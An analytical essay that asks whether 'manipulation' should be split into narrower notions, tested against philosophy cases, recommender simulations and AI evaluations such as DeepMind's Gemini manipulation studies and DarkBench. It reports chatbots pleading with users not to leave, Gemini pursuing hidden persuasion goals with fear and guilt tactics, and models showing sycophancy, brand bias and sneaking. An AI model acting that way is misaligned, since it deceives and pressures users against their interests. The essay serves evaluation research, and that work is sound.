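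Klenk and Hancock judge Cordula by how well she responds to reasons and whether she endorses what she does. These criteria test her capacity for self-government and how she exercises it, and she meets them. But Klenk and Hancock also describe the app's influence as "overpowering and illegitimate", and an influence is illegitimate when nobody has the authority to exert it. So even if they are right about Cordula, they have shown only that manipulation can leave a person's capacity for self-government and her exercise of it intact. It might still violate her right to govern herself. That right isn't obviously at stake in Cordula's case, since she chose to use the app, but it would be if her employer had installed Breakthrough on her phone without telling her.

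Klenk and Hancock seem right that a claim about damage to capacity needs evidence. They recommend studying the experiences that lead people to feel that technology has compromised their autonomy. Such studies would probably miss influence that people never notice. Researchers could also tell Uber drivers how the company chose the earnings target and ask whether they still stand by their decision to keep driving. Their answers would give some evidence of whether the decision was authentic, although a driver who had a bad night might disown a choice he made freely.

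The exercise of autonomy is probably the most useful of the three senses for the successor notion. If an autonomy violation required damage to a person's capacity for autonomy, the notion would leave out nearly all everyday manipulation. If it were any infringement of the right to autonomy, the notion would include the uninvited surgery, which is not manipulation, and people would have to settle who may influence whom before they could apply it. A violation of the exercise of autonomy is interference with a particular choice, which people can at least investigate. Whether the interference wronged the person is a separate question that her consent will often settle.

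### Harm as a comparison

Philosophers have had trouble defining harm, much as they have with autonomy, even though harm looks easier to define. Ben Bradley called the notion of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved notions (recounted in Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022, *A Causal Analysis of Harm*). Replacing "manipulation" with "harmful steering" may therefore exchange one disputed concept for another.

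The most widely accepted definition is the counterfactual comparative account. On this account, an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula. They compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, because "without it" can mean different things. For a drug, the default might be a placebo, and for a negligent doctor it might be standard care. When both results are known, the harm is

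harm = max(0, well-being under the default − actual well-being).

Benefit is defined the same way, with the two terms reversed. The "max" means harm is never negative, so an action that left someone better off has zero harm and positive benefit. If we don't know what would have happened under the default, we average the harm over the possibilities, weighting each by its probability given what did happen.

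Richens and colleagues illustrate the definition with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the others, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. A second treatment cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so the survival rate is the same. The first treatment causes no deaths, but half of the patients whom the second kills would have recovered without it. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the second treatment's expected harm is 0.1 per patient and the first's is 0. The second treatment matches the first's survival rate because it saves more of the patients who would otherwise have died.

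Recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts that a user sees, could differ in the same way. One might help some people a little, while another helps many but ruins the lives of a few. Both could have the same effect on their users' average well-being, so a company that looked only at averages wouldn't notice the difference.

### One recommender and three baselines

Suppose Maya joins a video app in January, when she mostly watches gardening videos and has a well-being of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. The app's recommender gradually moves her towards angry political videos, and by December her well-being is 55. But her mother also died that year, and without the app Maya would have been lonelier and her well-being would have been 50. With a different recommender, which kept suggesting gardening videos and led her to a local club, it would have been 70. These numbers are invented,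 and we have to imagine that someone knows them.

| Baseline | Well-being under the baseline | Actual well-being | Harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's state in January | 60 | 55 | 5 | 0 |
| Life without the app | 50 | 55 | 0 | 5 |
| A different recommender | 70 | 55 | 15 | 0 |

So the same year on the same app harmed Maya slightly, helped her slightly or harmed her considerably, depending on the baseline. The arithmetic is correct in each row, but the results differ because each baseline corresponds to a different question.

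Maya may prefer to compare herself with how she was in January, since that is the only alternative she has experienced and the easiest to measure. But this comparison counts the effects of her mother's death as effects of the app. In their survey of definitions, Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that people change without being manipulated and that many changes are good, as when a news recommender keeps them informed. The company will probably prefer to compare the app with life without it, but almost any product looks good to a lonely user by that standard. A critic might compare the app with the different recommender, because the company could have built it, but someone can nearly always imagine a better product. If the baseline is what competitors offer, a company counts as doing no harm so long as its competitors are equally bad.

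Beckers and colleagues define an event as harmful when it causes an outcome worse than a default level of well-being. They don't think there is one correct default, and they regard this as an advantage because it makes clear what people disagree about. For example, suppose an automated system overlooks a patient's brain tumour, and he dies. Everyone agrees that a human would probably have found the tumour, but also that the system is more accurate than humans overall. The family compares his death with what a human diagnosis would have achieved, while the hospital compares it only with what could have happened under its policy of using the system. They can then argue directly about which comparison is fair.

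Choosing a baseline doesn't solve every problem, because somebody else may have been about to cause the same harm. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have been no better off without the bombing, so the simple comparison implies that it didn't harm them, which seems wrong. A company could similarly argue that Maya's brother would have sent her the political videos anyway. Beckers and colleagues handle such cases with a definition of causation that lets us hold some actual facts fixed. The rebels in fact killed nobody, and if we hold that fixed while imagining that the drone didn't strike, the refugees survive. Likewise, if we hold fixed that Maya's brother sent her nothing, the app can still count as the cause.

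### Estimating how people would have changed anyway

Maya's score also depends on whose preferences we use. By December she may love the political videos that she would have hated in January. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) scored what simulated users watched by the preferences the users had at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the "natural" preferences they would have developed without the recommender's interference.

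The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximised immediate engagement, with two that used reinforcement learning to maximise total reward over time. One of these was rewarded only for engagement, while the other was also rewarded for showing videos that suited users' initial and natural preferences.

| Recommender | Scored by current preferences | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by "natural" preferences |
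|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with credit for earlier and natural preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that optimized only for long-term engagement scored best when judged by users' current preferences and worst by the other two standards. It had shifted users towards tastes that made them more predictable, and so easier to engage. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that shifting tastes this way would increase engagement, and they say that real systems won't necessarily have the same incentive. Still, the results show that a recommender can score well on a measure of satisfaction by changing what satisfies people.

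"Natural" preferences are very hard to estimate, although they seem like the best standard because they allow people to change. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would know how people's preferences would develop if they could see and absorb all content. Nobody can do that, so there are no data, and they instead use the preferences people would develop if the app showed them videos at random. This removes the recommender's choices but not the app's influence, because a random selection still depends on which videos the app holds. In the simulation, random videos also shifted users' preferences, in the opposite direction from the engagement-seeking recommenders.

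Even the effect of random videos is hard to predict for real people. Researchers can observe what Maya clicks on but not what she prefers, so they have to assume how the two are related. Their records also come from people whom earlier recommenders have influenced. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, add that when a system's predictions improve, it is hard to tell whether the system has learned about its users, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to behave predictably. An experiment that kept some people off the app for a year would help, but it would mainly estimate an average effect and couldn't establish what Maya in particular would have been like.

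A natural change need not be a good one, either. Ashton and Franklin criticise the random baseline because some people welcome the changes a recommender causes. For example, one man dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, since he feels he is missing out. His wish is a meta-preference, a preference about his own preferences. If a cookery app taught him to enjoy mushrooms, the change would be unnatural by the random baseline, but it would be what he wanted. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that could predict such effects should ask users for permission first. They concede that it might instead change users' meta-preferences and then get their permission legitimately.

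### Covert help and honest harm

The friends who secretly keep you from drinking by posting articles are a useful test, because their influence is covert but beneficial. If the baseline is the evening you had planned, they haven't steered you to harm. If they did anything wrong, they violated your autonomy, as Susser and colleagues believe they did. A critic would answer that you read true articles, reasoned from a concern you already had, and did what you thought you should do. It is hard to say what went wrong in that exercise of autonomy. The friends did conceal why they posted the articles, but people often don't say why they mention something useful.

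One could also argue that the friends did some harm after all. Sunstein observes that dignity may be either part of a person's welfare or a separate value. If it is part of welfare, the friends harmed you by secretly managing your evening, and they have to weigh that harm against the hangover they spared you. If it is separate, no measure of welfare will include it, and a company that tested only for harmful steering would approve any secret influence that made its users healthier.

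For the opposite case, suppose Leo thinks his friend Priya should leave a secure job to open a bakery. He gives her accurate figures, mentions the risks and admits he would love a bakery nearby. She thinks it over for a month and agrees. The bakery fails, and she loses her savings. Leo hasn't violated her autonomy in any of the three senses. But he moved her towards an outcome worse than keeping her job, so this is harmful steering even though he was honest.

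Critics will say that this makes the notion far too broad, since it treats honest advice that turned out badly like a fraud that cost the same amount. A defender could judge influence by the harm it was reasonable to expect. Richens and colleagues calculate the harm an action did, given its outcome, separately from the harm to expect before anyone takes it. If bakeries like Priya's usually succeed, the expected harm of Leo's advice may have been low. But this standard won't clear everyone who argues honestly. A doctor may expect an accurate diagnosis to make her patient miserable, and it may do so even if no treatment is available. She can defend telling him by saying that he had a right to know, but then she is appealing to his autonomy to justify the harm.

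Expected harm counts against James, who used good arguments against God's existence to drive his cousin Jacques to suicide. James concealed his purpose, so Susser and colleagues could also object that his influence was hidden. But if he had announced at the start that he stood to inherit, Jacques could have taken this into account, and on their view the decision would have been his own. Only the notion of steering people to harm would then apply, not that of violating autonomy. Yet it would apply equally to a philosopher whose book contained the same arguments and had the same effect on Jacques, and most people would blame James much more than the philosopher.

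## Whether the five notions cover the cases the old word covered

Harmful steering doesn't distinguish James, who seems to be a manipulator, from the philosopher, who doesn't. To find out how often the five notions miss distinctions like this, we can apply them all to cases that philosophers have already argued about. Three of these cases haven't appeared earlier in this report.

Cohen calls one of them Salami, after the tactic of getting what you want one slice at a time. Daphne wants Gabby to choose D rather than A, because D would benefit Daphne. Gabby has no preference between the two. Daphne gives her good reasons to choose B, which makes C seem a natural next step, and then good reasons for C and for D. Suppose A is joining a choir and D is running a community garden. Daphne asks Gabby to water the plants for a week, then to organise the watering rota, then to take charge. Each request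 is sensible, and Gabby never learns that Daphne planned them all.

Another case comes from the philosopher Kate Manne. In the usual retelling, Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who have neglected her, and the gifts make them feel guilty. She may not realise that she gives them for this reason.

The last case is a guilt trip that Anne Barnhill described and Klenk discusses in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes. He thinks she ought to feel extremely guilty, and he hides nothing. She cancels the trip.

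### Eight cases and five notions

In the table, keeping quiet about a motive does not count as deception. An autonomy violation has to interfere with a particular choice, and the baseline for harm is what would have happened if the influencer had done nothing.

| Case | Deception | Bias exploitation | Emotional exploitation | Autonomy violation | Harmful steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iago convinces Othello that Desdemona is unfaithful | yes | disputed | yes | yes | yes |
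| A companion chatbot pleads with a user to stay | disputed | disputed | disputed | disputed | disputed |
| Mike makes Janice feel guilty about her trip | no | no | disputed | disputed | disputed |
| Joan gives extravagant gifts | no | disputed | disputed | no | disputed |
| The beggar approaches a father in a chocolate shop | no | no | disputed | disputed | no |
| Daphne leads Gabby to D step by step | no | disputed | no | disputed | no |
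| Smith says "No clue!" to get rid of a passer-by | yes | no | no | disputed | no |
| Leo's honest advice costs Priya her savings | no | no | no | no | yes |

Emotional exploitation may already cover Iago's treatment of Othello. Othello treats a lost handkerchief as proof of adultery, which looks like an error of judgment that Iago could predict, but jealousy may fully explain the error.

The chatbot's plea deceives only people who believe it, and only if something about the chatbot or its maker counts as intent. When the chatbot in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues said "I fear being left alone again", one participant assured it, "You have been more than enough", but others plainly didn't believe it. Whether the plea exploits a bias depends on whether being polite to software is a mistake and on why the company kept such lines. If the plea doesn't exploit guilt, it is unclear which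 emotion it does exploit. Anger explained why people sent extra messages but not why they stayed longer, and curiosity, if anything, made people leave sooner. As for autonomy, the plea went against the user's decision to leave but didn't prevent anyone from leaving. The harm was trivial in the experiment but might not be if users heard such pleas over many nights.

In Mike's case, whether Janice's guilt is fitting depends on how dangerous New York is and how much her parents' worry should count. She knows what Mike is doing, so she can allow for it, but his repeating it all weekend might still wear her down. She loses a holiday but is spared her parents' distress, and Klenk grants that someone could doubt whether this harms her.

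**Joan.** People tend to feel they owe something for a gift. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Irving uses this tendency when he does Tonya a small favour before asking for what he wants. But returning favours is usually a good habit, so the tendency may not be a bias. If the relatives did neglect Joan, some guilt is appropriate, and what matters is whether her gifts produce too much of it. The harm depends on whether a lavish present makes up for feeling guilty.

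In the beggar case, the father may have been too embarrassed to refuse, and the beggar's timing might also count as interfering with his choice. Cohen would reply to both points that the father acted on his own values.

**Daphne.** Daphne expects small steps to work better than a direct request, so the steps must influence Gabby in some way that the reasons for D do not. However, someone who doesn't mind which option she ends up with makes no mistake by drifting into one. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would probably say the hidden plan undermined Gabby's autonomy, while Cohen thinks her decision-making was sound at every step.

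Smith was trying to affect only one of the passer-by's choices, whether to keep talking to him, although on some views every lie interferes with the hearer's choices.

### Uncovered, multiply covered and newly covered cases

Most people would call the first six cases manipulation, or at least understand why someone would. Only Iago's has a "yes" in any column, but each of the other five has at least one disputed entry. The five notions therefore cover all six cases if every dispute is settled in their favour, but only Iago's if every dispute is settled against them. The disputed cases include a commercial product that people use every day. The proportion of disputed cases means little, because philosophers invented most of these cases to challenge definitions. But coverage clearly depends on unsettled standards, such as when guilt is fitting and what counts as interfering with a choice.

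Emotional exploitation plausibly covers the chatbot, at least for users who feel they must comfort it, and it covers Mike if New York is about as safe as other places people go on holiday. We would need to know more about the neglect to say whether it covers Joan. The argument that it covers the beggar is weaker, and the argument that it covers Daphne is the weakest.

Four of the notions plainly apply to Iago. This isn't an objection to them, because one scheme can involve several wrongs, but adding up the labels would count the scheme four times. Klenk's variation in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, in which Desdemona really has been unfaithful, is a harder case for them. Othello's belief is then true and some jealousy is appropriate, so two of the four labels fit less well, though Iago may still have deceived him about the evidence. But Othello could complain as bitterly as before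 about how Iago led him to the belief.

The successor notions newly cover the last two cases. Philosophers disagree about whether Smith's lie is manipulation, but nobody would call Leo's advice that. Including Smith's lie is at most a minor problem, but including Leo's advice is a more serious one. Unless we consider only expected harm, a chatbot that gave honest career advice would be guilty of harmful steering whenever a user followed the advice and was unlucky.

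### A hidden plan made of honest steps

Daphne's requests seem manipulative because of the plan that connects them, and each is unobjectionable on its own. Applying the five notions to the whole sequence doesn't help much either. Gabby ends up no worse off, and she has no false belief about the plan because she has never wondered whether there is one. If she asked Daphne, "Are you leading up to something?" and Daphne said no, this would be an ordinary case of deception.

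We could add a sixth notion, covert sequencing, which means planning a series of influences to bring someone to an outcome chosen in advance, and hiding the plan. This is fairly precise, since investigators could look for evidence of the plan and check whether anyone disclosed it. But it also covers friends who organise a surprise party. To exclude them, we could use a condition from *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, a draft paper on well-meant manipulation, which says that people may intervene secretly only if they can presume that the person would welcome it. Most people like surprise parties, but someone whose friends keep seating her next to eligible strangers may wish they would stop.

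With that condition, covert sequencing is a usable notion that is much narrower than manipulation. It still leaves out the beggar, who makes only one request. We could include him by counting any secret choice of circumstances, not just a series of steps. That would still leave out Barnhill's camping trip, in which one parent asks the children whether they want to go before the other parent has agreed. To include that case, we would have to drop the secrecy as well. The sixth notion would then be something like getting people to do what you want by arranging matters in a way they would object to, which is roughly what "manipulation" already meant. A sixth notion is therefore worth having only if its users accept that it covers sequences and not the other cases.

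### Carelessness about reasons

Adding notions one at a time would be unnecessary if something unified the cases after all. Klenk thinks that manipulation is careless influence. On his account, someone acts manipulatively if and only if:

- they aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by some method, and
- they disregard whether the method reveals to that person whatever reasons there may be to do, think or feel it.

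A manipulator can plan everything in detail and still be careless in this sense. Iago is an example, because he chooses whatever will work on Othello and doesn't care whether it shows Othello any real reason. Klenk compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

The account gives the right result for Leo, who chose accurate figures because they would show Priya the reasons for and against. It handles Joan too, since Klenk doesn't require manipulators to be conscious of what they are disregarding. The beggar shows the father a real reason to give, but he presumably chose his moment because it was effective, and would have chosen it even if it hadn't shown the father a reason. Mike's case is less clear. Klenk counts him as a manipulator, but Mike tells Janice about something he regards as a good reason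 to stay home.

Daphne is careless if she would have dropped the good arguments as soon as something else worked better. A more scrupulous Daphne would refuse to take any step she couldn't support with a good reason. She would have the same hidden plan and get the same result, but on Klenk's account she wouldn't be manipulating anyone. Some people will agree that her scruples make the difference, while others will think Gabby has the same complaint against both Daphnes.

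The account also covers many things that nobody complains about. Smith counts as a manipulator, and so does someone who pats a colleague on the shoulder to cheer her up without considering whether the pat reveals any reason to be cheerful. Klenk admits that very many economic interactions will count, because sellers don't usually aim to reveal buyers' reasons. He also allows that coercion may be a form of manipulation. He accepts these results because he thinks manipulation isn't always objectionable. But a regulator who adopted the account would need another concept to identify the sales practices worth prohibiting.

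Klenk's account is more useful for asking why a company designed a product as it did. His example is Headspace, a meditation app that sends its users reminders. We can ask whether the company would still have sent the reminders if they kept people using the app but revealed no reason to meditate. Its internal records might contain the answer. But Klenk also suspects that most machines can't aim to reveal reasons at all, because they don't understand what a reason is. If so, a chatbot that aimed to influence its user would be careless under his account whether it gave her sound advice or made the plea.

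### Control from within

Cohen suggests, as an intuition, not a definition, that manipulators control people by operating them from within. Manipulation uses a person's agency for someone else's ends instead of suppressing it as coercion does. For example, a good salesperson gets a buyer to want the product. Manipulating someone this way requires some understanding of how their mind works.

The suggestion fits Iago, Mike, the beggar and Daphne. It also excludes Smith, who needed no insight into the passer-by to say "No clue!", so it matches ordinary usage better than Klenk's account does. It fits Joan less well, because she may have no plan. It also fits the chatbot less well, because everyone assigned to the plea in the experiment received the same prewritten sentence, which took no more insight into the individual than Smith's lie did. Cohen could reply that the apps' original lines came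 from a process that had adapted to human psychology, but then control would no longer require anyone to understand the target.

*On Leaving Well Enough Alone* proposes that what manipulative acts share is the manipulator's attitude, roughly that other people are playthings. The heroine of the film *Amélie* secretly arranges a love affair and persuades a widow that her late husband had wanted to come back to her. She means well and mostly makes people happier, but on this view she is still manipulative, because she directs their lives as if they were characters in her film. A chatbot may have no such attitude, so this account fits software even less well than Cohen's does. The paper also tentatively suggests that manipulative acts are wrong for a variety of reasons. If so, finding what they have in common wouldn't give us a single explanation of why they are wrong.

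"Control" is a vague word, since comedians also work on their audience's psychology. One way to make it more precise is to ask whether the target would have chosen differently if the influencer had wanted something else. If Daphne had needed another alto, Gabby would probably have ended up in the choir. If Leo hadn't wanted a bakery nearby, he would presumably have given Priya the same figures. This test separates Daphne from Leo without using the concept of manipulation. It also counts a barrister as controlling, since he would have argued the other side for a different client, but Cohen might accept that because he includes lawyers among everyday manipulators.

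Neither Klenk's account nor Cohen's fits every case, but each fits enough of them that we can't just assume the cases have nothing in common, as the argument for splitting the concept does.

### Cases that may need no name

Someone who wants to split the concept can reply that some of the uncovered cases aren't wrong, so nobody needs a word for them, since developers don't have to test for them and legislatures don't have to forbid them. The father gave money to a person who needed it, and Gabby got something she was happy with. Cohen denies that manipulation is inherently bad, and his examples include setting your own alarm clock ten minutes fast and telling a small daughter that dressing quickly will prove she is grown up.

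The reply is stronger than it may look. If we change the story so that Gabby would have been happier in the choir, it counts as harmful steering, and if Daphne lies about her plan, it counts as deception. The five notions fail to cover the story only when Daphne is honest and Gabby loses nothing.

But the reply assumes that secretly arranging someone's choices isn't wrong as long as she doesn't end up worse off. Suppose Daphne goes on like this for ten years, picking Gabby's job, flat and friends, and Gabby is content with each of them. If Gabby found out, she would probably feel wronged, and she would say that Daphne had manipulated her. Defenders of the five notions could call this an autonomy violation, but they would have to explain what Daphne interfered with, given that Gabby had good reasons for every choice. And even a friend who thought Daphne had done nothing wrong might want to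 warn Gabby about her, which would be hard to do using only the five notions.

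## What AI evaluations gain from measuring the parts

The five notions don't cover cases like Daphne's, which counts against them, but a company that tests chatbots might accept a few such gaps in return for better measurements. It would hope that narrower notions give raters clearer labels, help developers see what to fix and make models easier to compare.

A company evaluating a chatbot must first decide which behaviour to count, such as false statements or appeals to guilt. It can then measure how often the chatbot behaves that way, which researchers call propensity, and how much the behaviour changes what people think or do, which they call efficacy. Whether those people end up worse off has to be measured separately, against a baseline.

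### Propensity, efficacy and harm

A single "manipulation score" can hide differences in these quantities. For example, one chatbot might pressure users in 300 of every 1,000 conversations and change the decisions of 2% of those users, while another pressures users in only 30 conversations but changes the decisions of 20%. Each changes six decisions per 1,000 conversations, so multiplying propensity by efficacy would give both the same score, even though the first pressures ten times as many people. The score would also be the same whether the six decisions were about chatting for another minute or selling a house.

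El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, drew a similar distinction in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). They separated the harm in the process of manipulation, which comes from interfering with how someone decides, from any harm in the outcome. They noted that even rational persuasion can have a harmful outcome, as Leo's advice to Priya did.

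El-Sayed and colleagues kept "manipulation" as an umbrella term, but they built their definition out of narrower notions. On their account, a chatbot's output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

- It is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour.
- It works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
- It is likely to degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of people's decision-making.

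The definition requires either bias exploitation or deception, together with something close to an autonomy violation. It doesn't require harm to the person or success, because it concerns what an output is likely to do. A rater can therefore apply it to a transcript without knowing whether the user changed her mind.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose a judge reads 1,000 conversations with each of two models and flags 100 from each as manipulative. By that score, the models are equally bad. But 80 of model A's flagged conversations contain falsehoods and 20 contain emotional pressure, while for model B the numbers are reversed.

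Model A's developer should find out why the model says false things, and could check its claims against sources or stop rewarding it for agreeing with users. Model B's developer might remove an instruction to keep users talking, or train the model on examples of simple goodbyes. Nobody could predict from the original score how much fact-checking would reduce each model's flagged conversations. If it eliminated the falsehoods from three-quarters of the conversations that contain them, model A's flagged conversations would fall from 100 to 40, but model B's only to 85.

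That calculation assumes that no conversation contains both problems. In practice some would, because a chatbot that says "My memory will be wiped if you log off" may be lying and putting pressure on the user in the same sentence. The numbers might then look like this:

| Conversations per 1,000 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehoods only | 60 | 10 |
| Emotional pressure only | 20 | 80 |
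| Both | 20 | 10 |
| Total flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Deception score (all conversations with falsehoods) | 80 | 20 |
| Pressure score (all conversations with pressure) | 40 | 90 |
| Sum of the two scores | 120 | 110 |

Adding the scores makes model A look worse than model B, but only because more of its conversations count twice. To get the number of flagged conversations, we have to subtract the overlap:

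flagged = falsehoods + pressure − both.

For model A, that is 80 + 40 − 20 = 100. If the developer published only the scores of 80 and 40, readers couldn't work out the total. It could be as low as 80, if every conversation with pressure also contained a falsehood, or as high as 120, if none did.

The developer needs to know which labels overlap to predict what a remedy will do. If fact-checking removes a false claim but the model keeps pleading, the conversation should still be flagged. If the false claim itself put pressure on the user, removing it solves both problems. Five labels can occur in 31 combinations, which is too many for a summary, but a developer could report the common ones. Even without overlap, adding the scores would be a mistake unless a falsehood and a guilt trip were equally bad.

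### Google DeepMind's experiments

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured propensity and efficacy separately. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which is no longer the newest Gemini model. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 about a public policy, two fictitious investment funds or two fictitious food supplements. Some then discussed the subject with Gemini for at least five exchanges, while others read cards with one-sided information. Everyone then gave a final opinion and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

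Gemini always had a hidden goal, such as getting people to oppose the policy. In one condition, the researchers told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, they specified no tactics and told it not to deceive anyone. For the policy studies, another language model checked each of Gemini's replies for eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning a group of people, casting doubt on other sources, casting doubt on the user's perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity.

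| Policy studies | Gemini told to use the tactics | Gemini given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies containing at least one tactic | 30.3% | 8.8% | not applicable |
| People who moved at least halfway to full agreement, having started neutral or on the promoted side | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| People who signed a petition for the promoted side | 40% | 39% | 34% |

Gemini used the tactics more than three times as often when instructed to, but its effect on people's opinions about policy did not differ significantly. So a developer who trained a model to avoid these tactics couldn't assume that it would become less influential. The results for the other subjects were less uniform. For supplements, 59% of people strengthened their preference after talking to Gemini when it was instructed to manipulate, 50% after talking to it when it had only the goal, and 58% after reading the cards.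 But the researchers counted tactics only in the policy studies, so we can't tell from these differences which tactics worked.

Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because people may have changed their minds in response to good arguments, bad tactics or both. They also looked for correlations between individual tactics and changes of mind. People were less likely to move towards Gemini's side if it had appealed to fear or guilt in the conversation, and more likely to if it had maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. However, Gemini may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. The researchers also made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and present the analysis as exploratory. To find out what each tactic does, they would have to assign tactics at random, as the companion-app researchers did with farewells.

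The studies also did not measure harm directly, partly because harming the participants would be unethical. The researchers treat changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for harm. But Gemini recommended the safer fund to some people and the riskier one to others, and some who followed its advice may have chosen better than they would have otherwise. The results are therefore weak evidence of harmful steering.

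*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, suggests that measuring both efficacy and propensity will help people build more targeted remedies. That is plausible, but the study didn't test a remedy. The company has released the materials for the experiments, so other researchers could add a remedy and see whether it reduces the tactics, the influence or both.

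### A threshold for the whole

Google DeepMind uses a single umbrella notion of manipulation when making decisions about releasing models. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists levels of capability at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if its manipulative capabilities let it systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind describes the threshold as exploratory and says it may change considerably.

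This threshold concerns what a model could do for someone who misused it. A model that never manipulated anyone unprompted could still reach it, while one that constantly tried to make people feel guilty might not if its attempts had no effect. A model's propensity to manipulate is therefore the wrong thing to measure here, though it may be the right thing for a developer deciding how a chatbot should treat its users.

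Combining influence and harm is easier to defend in a threshold than in an average. In an average, a low score for one can offset a high score for the other, whereas this threshold requires both influence and harm. But it is unclear what the word "manipulative" adds. If a model used accurate facts to persuade millions of people to do something disastrous, evaluators might disagree about whether it had reached the threshold. Splitting the concept would at least make them say whether they were worried about the means or the result.

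According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, OpenAI decided in April 2025 to stop assessing, before release, the risk that its models might persuade or manipulate people, and to monitor for manipulation afterwards. But people who monitor real conversations also have to decide what to count.

### Different habits, same average

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, start by dividing dark patterns into six categories. The term comes from web design, where it means features that get users to act against their own intentions. They wrote prompts meant to provoke each kind of behaviour and used language models to generate more, for a total of 660. They then collected one reply to each prompt from each of 14 models and had three language models judge the replies.

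Two of the 14 models, both long since replaced, had almost the same average but behaved quite differently. They are good real counterparts to models A and B.

| Behaviour in DarkBench | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Brand bias: favouring its own maker's products | 8% | 63% |
| User retention: trying to become the user's friend | 65% | 84% |
| Sycophancy: being untruthful to support the user's views | 23% | 16% |
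| Anthropomorphization: presenting itself as a person | 76% | 33% |
| Harmful generation: producing dangerous content | 85% | 80% |
| Sneaking: changing the meaning of a text it was asked to rephrase | 77% | 52% |
| Average | 56% | 55% |

These figures are GPT-4o's judgments, including its judgments of itself. The other two judges also found much more brand bias in GPT-4o than in Mixtral, and more anthropomorphization in Mixtral. The separate scores are therefore useful in at least one way, because they show a stable difference that the average hides, though they don't explain it. Kran and colleagues suggest that Mixtral may have shown little brand bias because it was less capable, but a developer would need further experiments to find out.

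Another problem with the average is that not all the categories concern manipulation. One prompt for harmful generation asks for an essay in which a doctor recommends starvation diets. A model that writes the essay may do harm, but it is doing what the user requested and needn't be trying to influence her. Because Kran and colleagues published a score for each category as well as the average, anyone who wants to measure manipulation can leave this category out.

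The rates also depend on which model does the judging. Across all the models and categories, GPT-4o found dark patterns in 48% of replies, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 43% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 32%. The researchers found signs that a judge may favour models from its own developer, since Gemini rated the brand bias of Google's models more leniently than the other judges did. Comparing models scored by the same judge is safer than taking any of the percentages literally.

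None of them is comparable with the 8.8% from Google DeepMind's policy studies, because Kran and colleagues used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, while Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics in conversations with people discussing a policy. The same behaviour can also produce very different percentages depending on whether it is counted per reply or per conversation. If each reply had an independent 8.8% chance of containing a tactic, about 37% of conversations with five replies would contain at least one. Tactics probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the true figure lower.

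### Are narrower labels easier to apply?

Kran and colleagues also had three people label 1,680 replies and compared their labels with those of the model judges. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Depending on the judge, kappa was 0.90 to 0.98 for harmful generation, but only 0.44 to 0.49 for brand bias and 0.42 to 0.56 for sneaking. For sycophancy it ranged from 0.27 to 0.73.

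The choice of statistic matters. For sycophancy, kappa was 0.27, the lowest of these figures, although Gemini 1.5 Pro and the human labels agreed in 89% of cases. Sycophancy was rare, so two raters who said "no" nearly every time would agree on most replies even if they couldn't recognise it.

Akbulut and colleagues had a similar experience with their eight tactics. Their model judge was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples labelled by academic experts. On a harder set, drawn from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged and leaving out obvious negatives, it matched human labels only 57.3% of the time. Experts then labelled a small number of the hard cases. On another scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement with the model judge was 0.15, and their agreement with the laypeople was no better than chance, at −0.046.

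The hard set was designed to be difficult, so these figures don't estimate how often the judge was wrong in the main study. But they show that a narrow label can be as difficult to apply as a broad one. This may be because the definitions still require judgment. An appeal to fear stirs up "excessive" negative emotions by exaggerating or inventing dangers, and maligning a group includes blaming someone "unfairly". One of the policies in the studies would allow the police to use live facial recognition, a technology that has led to documented cases of innocent people going to jail, as noted on one of the cards. If Gemini describes such a case vividly, a rater has to decide how much fear the risk deserves, and the same difficulty makes emotional exploitation hard to define.

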